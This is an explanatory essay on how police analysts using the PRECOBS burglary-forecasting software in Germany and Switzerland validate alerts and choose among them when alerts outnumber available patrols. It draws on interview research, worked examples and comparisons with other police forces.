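# How police crime analysts choose among simultaneous algorithmic alerts

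## How a burglary forecast becomes a police alert

Predictive policing uses software to estimate where and when crimes are likely to happen, or who is likely to commit or suffer them, so that police can act beforehand. Some systems score individuals, while others mark areas on a map for a limited period. German police have mostly used place-based systems, above all against residential burglary. Gerstner (2023), in an evaluation for a Max Planck Institute, notes that burglaries rose sharply between 2007 and 2014. Egbert and Krasmann (2019) attribute the arrival of forecasting software mainly to the political trouble those rising figures caused.

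Several German and Swiss police forces tried PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System), a program from the Oberhausen company Institut für musterbasierte Prognosetechnik. After certain burglaries, according to Gerstner (2017), the software forecasts a higher probability of further ones in particular areas. It then produces an alert, a notice that a defined area, rather than a particular house, has a raised risk and may need action. The police analyst who runs the software, known as the operator, accepts or rejects each alert before it goes any further.

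Accepting an alert means asking a local station for about a week of extra patrols, and these requests can arrive faster than the station can meet them. One analyst with twenty active alerts told researchers that he chose among them at random. How alerts accumulate depends on what the software does and what it leaves to the operator.

### Where police have used PRECOBS

Swiss police began using PRECOBS in 2013, in the cantons of Zurich, Aargau and Basel-Landschaft, according to *Precobs* (2023), a short profile by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision systems. In Zurich, the user was the city police, according to the save.ch trade article *Useful forecasting tool*. Bavaria followed in October 2014 with a feasibility study in Munich and Middle Franconia, after which the state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung) announced that it would buy PRECOBS or a comparable program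 for permanent use. Baden-Württemberg ran a first trial in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe from October 2015 to April 2016 and started a second in August 2017.

About three years into the German experiment, six of the sixteen states were using forecasting software, mostly for urban areas, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Vor die Lage kommen*. Not all six used PRECOBS. North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, built its own system, called SKALA.

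The current users of PRECOBS are harder to establish. AlgorithmWatch reports that Basel-Landschaft stopped in 2020 because the program no longer met its requirements for crime analysis, and that the canton of Solothurn decided against PRECOBS and uses a different program, Picar. It gives no end date for Zurich or Aargau. PRECOBS is missing from Stadtpolizei Zürich's *Verzeichnis der Informationsbestände Stadtpolizei* (2024), the city force's inventory of its data systems as of May 2024. This is weak evidence that use has ended, because the inventory covers data holdings. It lists a separate register of all the force's IT applications, and a program in use could appear only there.

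During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bavaria's interior ministry confirmed to the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, that police had been using PRECOBS since 2014, but that answer is too old to establish whether they still used it in 2025. In *Neue Technik, alte Ungerechtigkeit*, a report for the campaign group Statewatch, Ferris and Lyall (2025) write that police in Germany, Switzerland and other European countries "are or were" using place-based forecasting, which leaves current use unclear. They also count three German states that currently use systems from the American company Palantir, but a force can have a contract with Palantir without having replaced its burglary forecasts. None of these publications identifies a force that was using PRECOBS or a direct successor in 2025 or 2026, and the only place where they document an end to its use is Basel-Landschaft.

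### Near repeats

PRECOBS is based on the observation that after a break-in, the risk of another rises for a while in the same neighbourhood. Criminologists call the later burglary a near repeat if it is close to the earlier one in space and time. They first studied the pattern in residential burglary and later tested for it in bicycle theft and theft from cars.

The usual explanation compares the burglar to a foraging animal that takes as much as it can for as little effort and risk as possible. Someone who has just broken into a flat knows how the balcony doors on that street are secured, when people come home from work and which path they can take to leave unseen. Because much of this knowledge applies to the building next door and almost none of it across town, the burglar has good reason to return to the same area soon.

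Many offenders do not fit this assumption. A burglar may take a single chance and never return, and many burglaries lead to no others. Raising an alert after every break-in would waste a lot of patrol time, so PRECOBS has to use the circumstances and location of burglaries to pick out those likely to be followed by others.

### From the crime report to the patrol car

Before a force starts using the program, the developer analyzes the force's past burglary records, usually covering five years. One result is a catalogue of triggers and anti-triggers. Triggers are features of a burglary that in the past signalled a higher chance of a near repeat, and anti-triggers are those that signalled a lower one. Both concern what the burglar stole, how and with what tools he got in, and what kind of house and area he chose.

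The other result is a map of near-repeat areas. The developer looks for districts where near repeats made up a high share of past burglaries, then simulates the program on old data to see which of these districts it would have forecast accurately. Only those become near-repeat areas, each with a 500 m wide fringe. Burglary patterns change with the season and from year to year, so the program has separate configurations for summer and winter time, and the developer recalibrates the areas with each new configuration. None of this involves machine learning. Operators in Baden-Württemberg said in interviews that they could usually see why the program had raised an alert.

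In an invented example, a couple in Stuttgart leave their flat at eight on a Tuesday morning in November and return at six in the evening to find the balcony door levered open and their jewellery gone. An officer takes the report and enters it into the police case system. PRECOBS imports the record at seven the next morning, in one of the three daily imports used in Baden-Württemberg's first trial. The program receives the time, the circumstances and a rough location. Under the data protection rules, it works with units of at least five households rather than addresses.

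The program compares the record with the catalogue. Suppose the levered balcony door, stolen jewellery and block of flats in the record all count as triggers in Stuttgart, and nothing in it counts as an anti-trigger. The block is also inside a near-repeat area, so both conditions are met and the program generates an automatic alert.

If the block had stood 300 m beyond the boundary, in the fringe, the program would not have generated an alert by itself. It would have shown the burglary in an overview of the fringe, along with any matching triggers, and the operator could have created an alert by hand. This operator alert would then have followed the same path as an automatic one. Operators often created alerts this way, and in Stuttgart they created more than the program did. If the block had stood 800 m beyond the boundary, the procedure would have excluded the burglary, however well it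 matched the catalogue.

The operator now reads the record behind the automatic alert. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021), a book based on three years of field research with German and Swiss police, describes this step at a Swiss station on a Monday morning in the summer of 2016. An officer imported the weekend's burglaries and checked each alert against the underlying data. He dismissed one because the break-in seemed to stem from relationship troubles and was therefore probably a one-off, and he confirmed the rest. The Stuttgart operator finds no sign of a private quarrel in the record and accepts the alert.

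By nine o'clock the local station has the relayed alert, a PDF with a map, facts about the first burglary and the hours when patrols would be most useful. The route can be longer. At the Swiss station, the officer's memo, with a colour-coded risk grid and recommended measures, went first to central planning and operations, which passed it on to the local stations.

The map shows a circle around the burgled flat, called the operational circle, with a radius of 500 m in Baden-Württemberg and 400 m in some other forces. Each force can choose the radius because the software does not preset it. A 500 m circle covers about 0.79 square kilometres and a 400 m circle about 0.50, so a patrol with the larger circle has over 50% more ground to cover.

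The station is supposed to send extra patrols into the circle at the recommended hours for seven days, counting the day of the burglary. On Wednesday evening a patrol car drives slowly through the streets around the flat. The officers get out and walk for a while, stop a van and ask two men for their papers. They may well never meet a burglar, but Egbert and Leese explain that such patrols work largely by deterrence, which depends on offenders seeing the police.

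The invented case uses typical timings. In the first Baden-Württemberg trial, alerts were relayed a median of two hours after data import and 20 hours after the burglary, counted from the midpoint of the period in which the burglary could have happened (here one o'clock on Tuesday). Near repeats followed the first burglary at a median of 50 hours, which for the couple's flat would be three o'clock on Thursday afternoon. On that pattern, half of any follow-up burglaries would have happened by 30 hours after the station received the alert, with most of the seven days still to run. If the couple had been on holiday and had reported the break-in a week late, the alert would have been of very little use.

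### How alerts pile up

An alert stays active until its period expires, whatever else happens. Suppose four more burglaries in the city lead to accepted alerts in the days after the first.

| Alert | Burglary | Relayed to the station | Last active day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday |
| B | Thursday | Friday | Wednesday |
| C | Friday | Saturday | Thursday |
| D | Saturday | Sunday | Friday |
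| E | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |

No day brought more than one new alert, yet on Monday all five are active. The general relation is simple:

average number of active alerts = new accepted alerts per day × days each alert stays active

The Stuttgart police relayed 111 alerts in the 183 days of the first trial, or about 0.6 a day. Each alert lasted seven days, so on average just over four were active at any moment. Karlsruhe, with 72 alerts, had just under three. Both figures are slightly too high, because most of the first day has usually passed by the time an alert reaches the station. They are also averages over half a year, and burglaries are not spread evenly over time. To have twenty active alerts, a desk would have to receive nearly three a day for a week, about five times the Stuttgart average.

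How long an alert stays active matters as much here as the number of burglaries. At the Swiss station that Egbert and Leese visited, the program estimated the risk for the next 72 hours only. If Stuttgart had let its alerts expire after 72 hours, with new ones arriving at the same rate, fewer than two would have been active on an average day. But there would have been no extra patrols against the near repeats that come later in the week.

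Active alerts become a problem when their number exceeds capacity, which is the number that the available staff can respond to in a given period. Four alerts spread over a large city may still be within capacity if they fall to four different stations, each with a car to spare.

### Validation and prioritisation

On the Monday with five active alerts, A and E might both fall to the same station, which has one patrol free between five and eight in the evening. Alert A, for the couple's flat, is in its last active day. Alert E is for a terraced house where someone came in through the cellar window on Sunday and took cash. The operator has checked both, and each burglary looks like the work of a professional who might return. The two circles are four kilometres apart, so one car cannot be visibly present in both.

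By this point the operator has finished validating the alerts, which means deciding whether each one is plausible on its own. The verdict on A does not depend on E. The station must still prioritise, which means deciding which of the plausible alerts to serve first, or at all. When or whether A gets a patrol therefore depends on E and on how many cars there are. Validation does not rank the accepted alerts, so if the operator has accepted *n* of them and the station can serve only *k*, someone still has to choose which *k* get a patrol.

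Validation removed few alerts in the first Baden-Württemberg trial, where operators accepted and relayed 183 of 206 forecasts, or about nine in ten. Operators could reject more forecasts to match the number of available cars, but then anyone reading the records later could not tell whether a forecast had been rejected as implausible or because no car was free.

E is a day old and near repeats tend to come early, so the patrol might do more good there. A commander who knew that A's circle held twice as many homes might still prefer A. Both arguments are about where a patrol would do more good, and the operator can accept A and E as plausible without having considered either argument.

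## What analysts say they do when alerts outnumber patrols

A force may keep a list of the alerts it relayed without recording why one got the available patrol car and another did not, so researchers have to ask the people who make that choice or watch them at work. Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese did both for *Criminal Futures*. Between 2016 and 2019 they studied eleven police forces: the cantonal forces of Aargau, Basel-Landschaft and Zurich, the Zurich city police, and the state forces of Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg, Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamburg, Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia. All eleven were using forecasting software, testing it or building their own. Six used PRECOBS at some point in those years, and most of the book's technical detail concerns that program.

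The two researchers held 62 semi-structured interviews, using a list of topics but letting the conversation take its course. Most interviewees were police officers, including analysts who ran the software, central planners, station chiefs, shift supervisors and patrol officers, though the researchers could not reach every level in every force. They also interviewed the senior officers who were introducing the software, and designers and programmers who had built it. They shadowed analysts at work, attended a 2018 meeting of PRECOBS users and ran a workshop with Swiss forces, which produced 40 sets of field notes. They also collected 378 documents, from user manuals to parliamentary debates.

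Egbert and Leese promised the participants anonymity, so they identify each interview in the book only by a number, such as I02. Readers can follow I02 across chapters but cannot tell which force he worked for. They also warn that their findings may not generalise easily, because forces differ so much in organisation and strategy.

### Twenty active alerts

One analyst, I02, at one point had twenty active alerts and said he could not act on them all. He had to review them by hand to decide which were of high quality and which to discard, but he had "no criteria for how to make such a decision", so he chose at random. He might go ahead with number eight or number ten, postpone the rest and see how things went. Later he might realise that he should have set different priorities.

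I02 was describing a peak ("at one point"), and he did not say how long it lasted or how often it recurred. A desk with Stuttgart's workload would not face such a peak on an ordinary day, though it might still have to choose among five or six alerts.

I02 described an arbitrary pick, a choice made without a stated reason and with unknown probabilities. He mentioned no dice, random number generator or other chance device. A lottery would have used such a device, with known probabilities, and could have given each of the twenty alerts the same chance. An analyst who picks arbitrarily may, without noticing, favor alerts near the top of the screen or in a district he knows well. I02 presumably spoke German, and his original phrase may have been closer to "arbitrarily" than to "at random".

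Postponing an alert differs little from discarding it when the alert lasts only a week. If I02 had postponed an alert for two days with the timings of the first Baden-Württemberg trial, more than half of any follow-up burglaries would have happened before the first extra patrol.

He later had doubts, but he would find it hard to learn whether he had chosen badly. A follow-up burglary in an area he had left without patrols would be an obvious sign. Other outcomes would tell him much less. If an area with extra patrols stayed quiet, the patrols might have deterred a burglar, or no burglar might have been planning to return. An analyst could work many busy weeks like this without learning which alerts he should have put first.

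I02 had criteria for validating individual alerts but none for prioritising among them. If the software raised an alert for a flat that had been empty for four weeks, he considered whether someone might have broken in to find a place to sleep. If only a PlayStation was missing, he suspected a relationship problem or drugs and saw no risk of a near repeat.

Egbert and Leese cite four interviewees, including I02, for the observation that operators had to weigh alerts against one another as well as check whether each was plausible. They quote only I02 of the four as choosing at random.

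### Patrols with no time to spare

I02 also explained why he could not pass on all twenty alerts. On a busy day between Thursday and Saturday, he said, patrol units at the stations near the city centre had no time to patrol because they went from a traffic accident to a burglary and then to a robbery. He concluded that forecasting would have "absolutely no effect" unless the stations got more staff, and that in principle every alert needed additional officers.

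Most of the eleven forces had no special units for patrolling risk areas, so regular patrols did it on top of their other duties. Criminologists sometimes call this fire brigade policing, because patrol cars rush from one emergency to the next. Egbert and Leese cite sixteen interviews besides I02's in which it came up, so the shortage of patrols has much broader support in their material than the random choice does.

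Egbert and Leese argue that forecasting often leads police to "do more with more", although its advocates had promised that it would let them do more with less. The software can find patterns a human analyst would have missed, so the number of known risks goes up even if the number of burglaries stays the same. Each newly discovered risk comes with a request for patrol time.

Alerts that an operator passes on may still not get a patrol. Nearly all the patrol officers whom Egbert and Leese interviewed said they tried to visit risk areas when they could. One said that his unit could in principle fit these visits into a shift, but that on some shifts nobody would manage to go. Orders kept coming from central dispatch, and in cases of doubt PRECOBS had the lower priority.

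Superiors had no good way to check whether officers patrolled the alert areas. Police unions opposed satellite tracking of patrol cars as spying on employees, and data protection law was also an obstacle. One interviewee complained that some colleagues accepted the alert handout, put it in their back pocket and forgot about it. Another said that an officer who spends three hours in a residential area where nothing happens has nothing to show the supervisor, while colleagues who spent the same time stopping cars on a main road may come back with three confiscated driving licences.

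When I02 chose number eight, he raised its chance of getting a patrol but did not guarantee one. A car that was passing through anyway might still have visited number nine. Without tracking, neither he nor his superiors could reliably compare his choices with what the patrols did.

### Tightening the software's criteria

Some operators tried to limit how many alerts they received. One interviewee, I03, said that when he got too many, he adjusted the criteria a bit to get "fewer alerts with better quality". When there was little activity, he loosened the criteria again and accepted lower-quality alerts. He added that the important thing was to know what he was doing. Egbert and Leese cite two other interviews for the same practice, and they found that only experienced, senior analysts dared to do it.

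Suppose a program normally issues an alert when a burglary matches two triggers, and an operator raises the requirement to three. In a busy week, this might cut twenty alerts to eight. Burglaries that match only two triggers no longer produce an alert, but the operator has not compared any of the twenty with each other. If the stations can respond to only three, somebody still has to choose three of the eight.

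The full effect could also take a week to reach the stations if the stricter criteria apply only to burglaries that come in after the change, because the older alerts would remain. Tightening the criteria would therefore help an operator who expects a busy period more than one who already has twenty alerts on the screen.

The practice also changes what an alert means from one week to the next. A burglary with the same stolen jewellery and levered door could lead to extra patrols in a quiet February but not in a busy November. Someone can still look up an alert that an operator rejected, but a burglary that falls below a stricter cut-off may produce no alert to look up unless the force records when the settings changed and reruns the old ones.

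### Doubtful alerts, gut feelings and second opinions

Some operators reduced the number of alerts, while others let doubtful ones through. More than once, interviewees hinted that it was safer to accept a doubtful alert than to justify a wrong rejection later. The official documentation also allowed operators to reject an alert only if they knew something that clearly contradicted it, such as an arrest of the burglar that police had not yet entered in the database. This rule makes sense for a single alert, but when many arrive together, it adds to the alerts that the stations cannot work through.

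I03, who deliberately reduced his alerts, is also one of the two interviewees whom Egbert and Leese cite for this cautious attitude. The two habits are compatible, because an operator who tightens the criteria never has to reject the excluded alerts one by one, which leaves no individual rejection for anyone to question. This is an inference from two passages in the book, and I03 may have had other reasons.

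Senior officers assured operators that they were free to overrule the software, and many did. Interviewees from some forces said they accepted about 50% of alerts, and others reported up to 80%. In the first Baden-Württemberg trial, operators accepted 89%. If the software generates forty alerts in a week and each lasts seven days, an operator who accepts half of them leaves stations with twenty active alerts at the end of the week, and one who accepts 80% leaves them with thirty-two.

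These percentages are hard to compare, however. Each of the book's two figures rests on round numbers given in three interviews. A force that has already tightened its criteria may accept nearly all the remaining alerts and still send out few. Operators may also have rejected some plausible alerts because patrols were busy. Two of the three interviewees behind the 80% figure are also among the four cited for weighing alerts against one another. People who accept more alerts would plausibly have more to choose from, but two interviews are far too few to establish a connection.

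Several operators cited gut feelings when Egbert and Leese asked why they overruled the software. One said that an operator sometimes had to overrule it on a gut feeling alone, and that the feeling was usually not far off. He considered an alert good when his own conclusion matched the system's.

Two of the three people quoted were explaining why they would act, although the paper presents their remarks as reasons for rejecting alerts. One described a wealthy neighbourhood of old houses. If it had no burglaries all summer and then two or three in a row, he expected more within two to five days, whether or not they counted as near repeats. The other said the system treats a near repeat as less likely once someone has interrupted and seen the burglar, but his unit worked with the alert anyway if it knew of a burglary series in the area. He said the unit had no formal criteria and decided case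 by case.

The second man called this a gut feeling, while the first thought that term a bit exaggerated and spoke of experience. Both gave reasons that another analyst could have written down and applied. But different operators may apply different reasons. A fourth interviewee said he would not pass an alert on if a witness had described the burglar, because a burglar who knows he was seen is unlikely to return. Given the same witness and a known series nearby, the two operators might well have made opposite decisions.

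Some forces had operators discuss their decisions. In one, an operator had to explain to a colleague why he wanted to accept or reject each alert before the two decided. In another, the team went through the alerts each morning. One force also gave its operators a checklist. A colleague can catch a weak argument, and the first operator has to put a gut feeling into words. But these discussions were about whether to accept or reject each alert, so two colleagues could agree on every alert without deciding which should get a patrol first.

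### "No criteria" and "better quality"

I02 said he had no criteria for choosing among alerts, while I03 could apparently adjust a setting and keep the better ones. If I03 was right, the same method should have helped I02.

In principle, a series of cut-offs can produce a rough ranking. Suppose slightly stricter criteria had reduced I02's twenty alerts to nine, and still stricter criteria had reduced them to four. Those four would form the top group, the other five the middle group and the remaining eleven the bottom group. With enough patrols for four alerts, he could have covered the whole top group, and with enough for only two, he would have had to choose from four alerts instead of twenty.

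He may have had reasons for not doing this, such as lacking access to the settings or the seniority to change them. He may also have used a different program from I03, since the eleven forces had several between them. Or he may have already tightened the criteria and been left with the twenty. In that case they might all have been of similar quality, and choosing among them at random would have been less careless than it sounds.

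I03's claim that stricter criteria gave better alerts is also uncertain. It was his own impression, and he gave no figures on how often near repeats followed the alerts he kept and the ones he lost. By "better quality" he may have meant only that a burglary matched more of the triggers. Even if such alerts do predict near repeats more accurately, a patrol might do more good somewhere else.

The two men did agree that they had to work out which alerts were of high quality, but I02 could not tell. It seems more likely that he lacked a rule he could rely on than that he knew nothing relevant about the twenty burglaries, although his statement alone is not enough to be sure. He readily judged single alerts, and other operators gave reasons for decisions that they put down to instinct or experience.

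### How far one statement goes

I02, an analyst responsible for choosing among alerts, said that at least once he had more alerts than the patrols could serve and chose without a reason. He could not say why he picked number eight. All the forces in the study had a person check the software's output before it went any further, and one interviewee stressed that the human makes the final decision. I02's account is enough to refute the common assumption that the person making that decision will have a reason for it.

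His account is somewhat credible because people seldom invent stories in which they look unprepared, and he volunteered that his selection might have been wrong. Anonymity made it safer for him to be frank and gave him no obvious motive to exaggerate. But he criticized the staffing levels, and a vivid example of overload supported his case for more officers.

The interviews don't show how common it was to choose alerts at random. One operator out of 62 interviewees is not a meaningful rate, because many of the interviewees were patrol officers, managers or programmers who never had to choose among alerts. That operator may have chosen at random once or every winter. The interviews were semi-structured, so interviewees didn't all answer the same questions, and an operator who said nothing about random choices may have had no occasion to mention them. Egbert and Leese chose the passage to illustrate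 the conflict between what the software produces and what a police force can do, not to count cases.

The statement is also I02's recollection of his choice. Egbert and Leese shadowed analysts at work, but this episode comes from an interview. Someone watching him over several busy weeks might have found that his "random" picks clustered in certain districts, or that he tended to take the newest alert. Checking this would require a list of all the active alerts, the ones he picked and when he picked them.

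### Evidence from other forces

Few studies describe a situation like I02's, and those that do mostly cover forces that organized the work differently. In Canada, Sanders and Condon (2017), in *Crime analysis and cognitive effects*, interviewed 42 crime analysts from eight police services. One said that she reported on crime trends and on strengths and weaknesses, and that management then chose the priorities. In weekly reports, her colleagues only suggested where officers might patrol when they had time. An analyst working this way would hardly ever have to choose number eight, because a manager or the patrol officers would make that choice. The manager's criteria are not necessarily better. Sanders and Condon also cite a group interview by Joseph and Corkhill with six intelligence analysts, who evaluated information mostly by informal methods they had taught themselves on the job.

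*In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is based on 31 months of observing how the Dutch police introduced a learning algorithm that predicted crime. The researchers followed the intelligence officers whose task was to translate the predictions for police managers. According to Marciniak's summary in *Algorithmic policing* (2022), these officers edited the predictions and largely abandoned them, because the managers wanted to know why they should target a particular area. Random choice would have been difficult to defend there, because an officer who has to explain to a manager why patrols should go to one area and not another needs a reason, even if it does not come from the software.

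Marciniak interviewed seven officers in an English force whose software gave them a number for each case, which I02 did not have. The software scored individual offenders, not areas, by multiplying their estimated risk of reoffending by a measure of the harm their past offences had caused. The officers could sort by this score, and senior officers used it in meetings about resources. The officers also applied their own filters, questioned individual scores and defended priorities that the scores left out. This suggests that a ranking can give officers a starting point while leaving the decision to them. But most of the seven were enthusiastic early users whom a manager had picked, and scoring known offenders is a different task from choosing among streets after a burglary. The interviews took place in 2018, so they are no newer than the German and Swiss fieldwork.

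More recent researchers still see a gap in knowledge about the everyday use of such systems. Galis, Gundhus and Vradis (2025), in *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing*, a collection of studies from the Nordic and Baltic countries and the United Kingdom, write that very little is known about how police adopt and adapt big data. Allen (2026), in his doctoral thesis from August 2026, *To police the future, from data to deployment*, combined eleven interviews with English police staff and academics, a review of 26 studies of police organisations and the records of 76 meetings of the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee. He reports an absence of research on how Western police forces develop and use predictive analytics in practice, and argues that the whole process is inherently fragile. These conclusions neither confirm nor contradict I02's account, which dates from the years when forces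 were only beginning to work with these programs.

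## Why analysts had no rule for ranking alerts

I02, the analyst with twenty active alerts, needed a reason to put number eight ahead of number nine. The software, paperwork and procedures around him instead gave operators plenty of help in deciding whether a single alert was believable.

### One alert at a time

When PRECOBS raises an alert, the operator opens the burglary behind it and sees missing values marked in yellow, triggers in blue and anti-triggers in magenta. The colours help the operator check how the program assessed the burglary. One interviewee, I79, described the task as a yes-or-no decision about whether the unit should distribute the alert, based on any criteria for or against it.

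All the alerts an operator accepts reach the station with equal standing, even if they are very different. For example, one burglary might match five triggers and have no missing values, while a second matches two and happened at an unknown time. Another interviewee, I80, said that the software used a certain probability threshold. A yes-or-no alert does not show how far a forecast exceeded a threshold.

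Egbert and Leese note that the map in the memo to the station shows neither how reliable the data are nor how confident the operator was that another burglary would follow. Most forces then shorten the memo further for patrol officers, who receive little more than the map. A supervisor with two memos sees two circles of the same size and cannot tell from them which alert the operator was more confident in.

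The program did offer one graded measure. It can overlay the map with coloured squares, each 250 m wide, ranging from green for the places with the fewest past burglaries to red for those with the most. A circle with a 400 m radius covers about the area of eight squares, so an operator could have counted the red squares in each of his twenty circles to rank them roughly. The ranking would have been poor, because the squares reflect a district's long-term record, while the alerts concern the next few days. It would also have sent patrols to the same districts repeatedly. Some forces stopped using the squares because patrol officers went almost exclusively to the red ones.

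PRECOBS operators could see the triggers, and often the coloured squares, but had no instructions for using either to rank alerts, so the missing number on the memo explains only part of the problem.

### The operator checklist

Egbert and Leese reproduce a checklist that one force gave its operators for automatic alerts. Alerts A and E from the invented week in Stuttgart show how much it helps an analyst choose between alerts. The same station had to handle both on Monday, when it had one free patrol. Suppose the owners of the terraced house in alert E were out between two and five on Sunday afternoon.

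| Question on the checklist | Alert A (flat) | Alert E (terraced house) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the burglar target living space, or only a basement or garage? | Living space | Living space |
| How recent is the burglary? | Six days old | One day old |
| Is the time of day known? | Between 8:00 and 18:00 | Between 14:00 and 17:00 |
| Could it have been an inside job? | No sign of it | No sign of it |
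| Did anyone see or identify the burglar? | No | No |
| Might police have arrested the burglar already? | No sign of it | No sign of it |

The operator has no grounds to reject either alert, and A and E get the same answers to four of the six questions on the checklist. The other two answers favour E, which is newer and has a narrower time window, so the station would know better when to send the car. But the checklist doesn't weight its questions. If A had been newer and E had still had the narrower window, each alert would have had one answer in its favour, and the operator would have had no way to choose between them. Adding a line such as "serve the newest alert first" would have given him a rule, though not necessarily a good one.

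The software documentation was even less help. It let operators reject only alerts they knew to be contradicted, so an analyst with twenty alerts had no way to rank the rest. Read strictly, the rule even forbids rejecting alerts for lack of patrol cars, as I02 had to do, because a shortage of cars does not contradict a forecast.

Research on automation had shown that people tend to follow a machine's recommendation even against their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. The police forces wanted their operators to be able to resist this bias, and the checklist and discussions with colleagues helped an operator argue against an alert he doubted. These aids were not designed to help an operator who believed all twenty alerts choose among them. PRECOBS operators were typically existing police staff who took a two-day course from the developer, so any rule for busy weeks probably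 had to come from their own force or their own experience.

### Blame for a wrong rejection

An operator has to explain his decision only if he rejects an alert and another burglary follows. If he rejects it and the area stays quiet, nobody notices. Accepting an alert carries little risk for him, because if a burglary follows, he can say he warned the station, and if none follows, the patrols may have prevented it.

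A short calculation shows how strongly this can push an operator towards accepting. Let *p* be the chance of a follow-up burglary, *B* the personal cost of being blamed for a wrong rejection, and *c* the personal cost of passing on an alert that comes to nothing. For the operator himself, rejecting is better only if

*p* × *B* < (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* < *c* / (*B* + *c*)

If being blamed is nineteen times as bad for an analyst as a wasted alert, he should reject only alerts with less than a 5% chance of a follow-up. If a wasted alert does him no harm, he should never reject any alert, even though the station loses the wasted patrol hours.

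*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of a Chicago police programme, describes the same trade-off in software that flags potentially problematic police officers. The researchers who built that model chose a threshold of 0.50, which treats missing a problem officer and flagging a good one as equally bad. The operators in Germany and Switzerland had no agreed threshold, so each had to set his own with his reputation in mind.

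There is some evidence that blame mattered, but not much. Two interviewees hinted at it, and Egbert and Leese report that forces expected operators to give reasons for rejecting alerts. But if operators had feared blame as much as in this example, they would have rejected far fewer alerts than some forces reported.

Fear of blame also explains the surplus of alerts better than it explains the missing rule. A written rule could have protected I02, because he could have cited it if a burglary had followed in an area he had ranked last. But whoever signed the rule would then have been responsible, and the force would have had a document showing that it had ranked one neighbourhood below another.

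Some forces had already learned that choosing among alerts was sensitive. When they began to publish alerts, municipalities complained that the warnings would scare off potential taxpayers. The forces then selected the alerts for publication by hand to spread them more evenly across the territory. This criterion had nothing to do with preventing burglaries, and it led to new complaints. One officer said that rural councils asked why police had published an alert for a place with so few burglaries. Such complaints may have discouraged some people from writing a ranking rule for patrols, but this is conjecture.

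### Analysts choose alerts, planners control patrols

Operators lost most of their influence once they had sent the memo to central planning and operations. I78, a senior officer, said that this unit checked which staff were available and decided when and where to deploy them, and that local supervisors then carried it out. According to I17, a chief instead added his own evaluation and either recommended measures or left the decision to the local stations.

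Choosing well between A and E requires knowing how many cars are free and which burglary is more likely to lead to another. The planner knows about the cars. The operator has read both burglary reports, but the planner receives only the memo, which leaves out how sure the operator was. Either of them could phone, and some operators did. I42 called himself "the guilty conscience" because he often rang or emailed colleagues to point out an alert. Sometimes they had already seen it, and sometimes they were surprised that there was a new one. An alert he rang about presumably had a better chance of getting a patrol than one he did not mention, so his calls may have worked as an unwritten ranking.

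Some memos did help planners cover more alerts with the same patrols. I78 explained that his unit marked certain alerts as dusk alerts and advised stations not to schedule staff for them on the morning shift. The same car can then cover a dusk alert and an early-morning alert, but planners with only one car must still choose between two dusk alerts four kilometres apart.

Many interviewees described this chain of command, so it is better documented than the influence of blame. It fits I02 less well, because he spoke as if the choice among the twenty alerts was his. In his force, the operator seems to have narrowed down the alerts before anyone else was involved. Divided authority may explain why the planners had no rule, but not why the person actually choosing had none.

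### What operators learned afterwards

An operator who saw the results of his choices could have worked out his own rule over a few winters, and operators did get some of this information. New burglaries kept arriving in the system, so anyone who looked could see a second break-in inside an active circle. In one force, a morning email to the stations listed the burglaries reported since the day before and any new alerts they had triggered. Memos could also include follow-up burglaries that police had already registered.

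Operators could not see whether a patrol had visited the site of an alert, because forces were not allowed to track their cars. Without this information, an operator can draw the wrong conclusion about which alerts to prioritize. Suppose that without patrols, another burglary would follow 30% of fresh alerts and 15% of older ones. Suppose also that patrols visit only the fresh alerts and prevent half of the burglaries there. The operator then sees another burglary after 15% of alerts in both groups. He would reasonably conclude that freshness makes no difference and stop using it to rank alerts, even though it had been working.

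The problem is older than forecasting software. *Brokers of Uncertainty?* (Abold, 2011) draws on observation of and interviews with police and intelligence analysts at three sites in the United States, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Its chapter "Analysts in the Dark" describes the lack of evaluation and feedback in their work, although Abold also reports cases in which they did receive feedback. He concludes that the analysts produced valuable knowledge about current threats but left the future largely unknown. The analysts he studied did not run burglary forecasts, so his findings support the general point about police analysis but cannot confirm what happened in I02's case.

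Operators thus had partial feedback on burglaries and no reliable feedback on patrols. Of the five explanations, this one bears most directly on I02's remark that he had no criteria. A better memo or clearer authority would have let him communicate a ranking, but he would still have needed to know which alerts to put first.

### Ranking schemes that police already had

Police already set priorities in other parts of their work, so an analyst might have borrowed a method from there, such as a crime harm index or one of the British schemes THRIVE and MoRiLE.

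A crime harm index gives each type of offence a weight, usually based on the prison sentence it would attract, so that a robbery counts for more than a bicycle theft. An analyst could combine such a weight with a forecast:

expected harm prevented = chance of a follow-up × harm of the offence × share of follow-ups that a patrol prevents

Suppose a harm index gives a residential burglary 20 points, alert A has a 10% chance of a follow-up burglary and alert E has a 20% chance, and a patrol prevents a quarter of follow-ups in either place. Sending a patrol to A would then prevent 0.5 points of harm on average, and sending it to E would prevent 1.0. If burglary counted for 200 points, the results would be 5 and 10, so a patrol at E would still prevent twice as much harm. The harm weight cancels out because both alerts concern the same offence. The weight would help a commander choose between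 a burglary alert and a street robbery alert, but I02 had to choose among twenty burglary alerts.

The whole difference between A and E in this example comes from the two percentages, and those are what the operator did not have.

THRIVE is a manual method for assigning priority levels to reported incidents. The letters stand for threat, harm, risk, investigation opportunities, the vulnerability of the victim and the level of engagement needed to resolve the issue, according to *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022), a survey of tools in British criminal justice. At first sight, THRIVE seems to separate the two alerts better than a harm index would. If the owner of the terraced house is 84 and lives alone, alert E scores higher for vulnerability.

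But she has already been burgled, and the extra patrols are meant to protect whoever comes next. Her age may be a good reason to send an officer to see her the same day, but it is almost no guide to who lives within 500 m of her house, and PRECOBS has no data on those people either. Investigation opportunities have the same drawback. A good fingerprint on the cellar window makes Sunday's burglary easier to solve, but it does not make a patrol in the area more useful.

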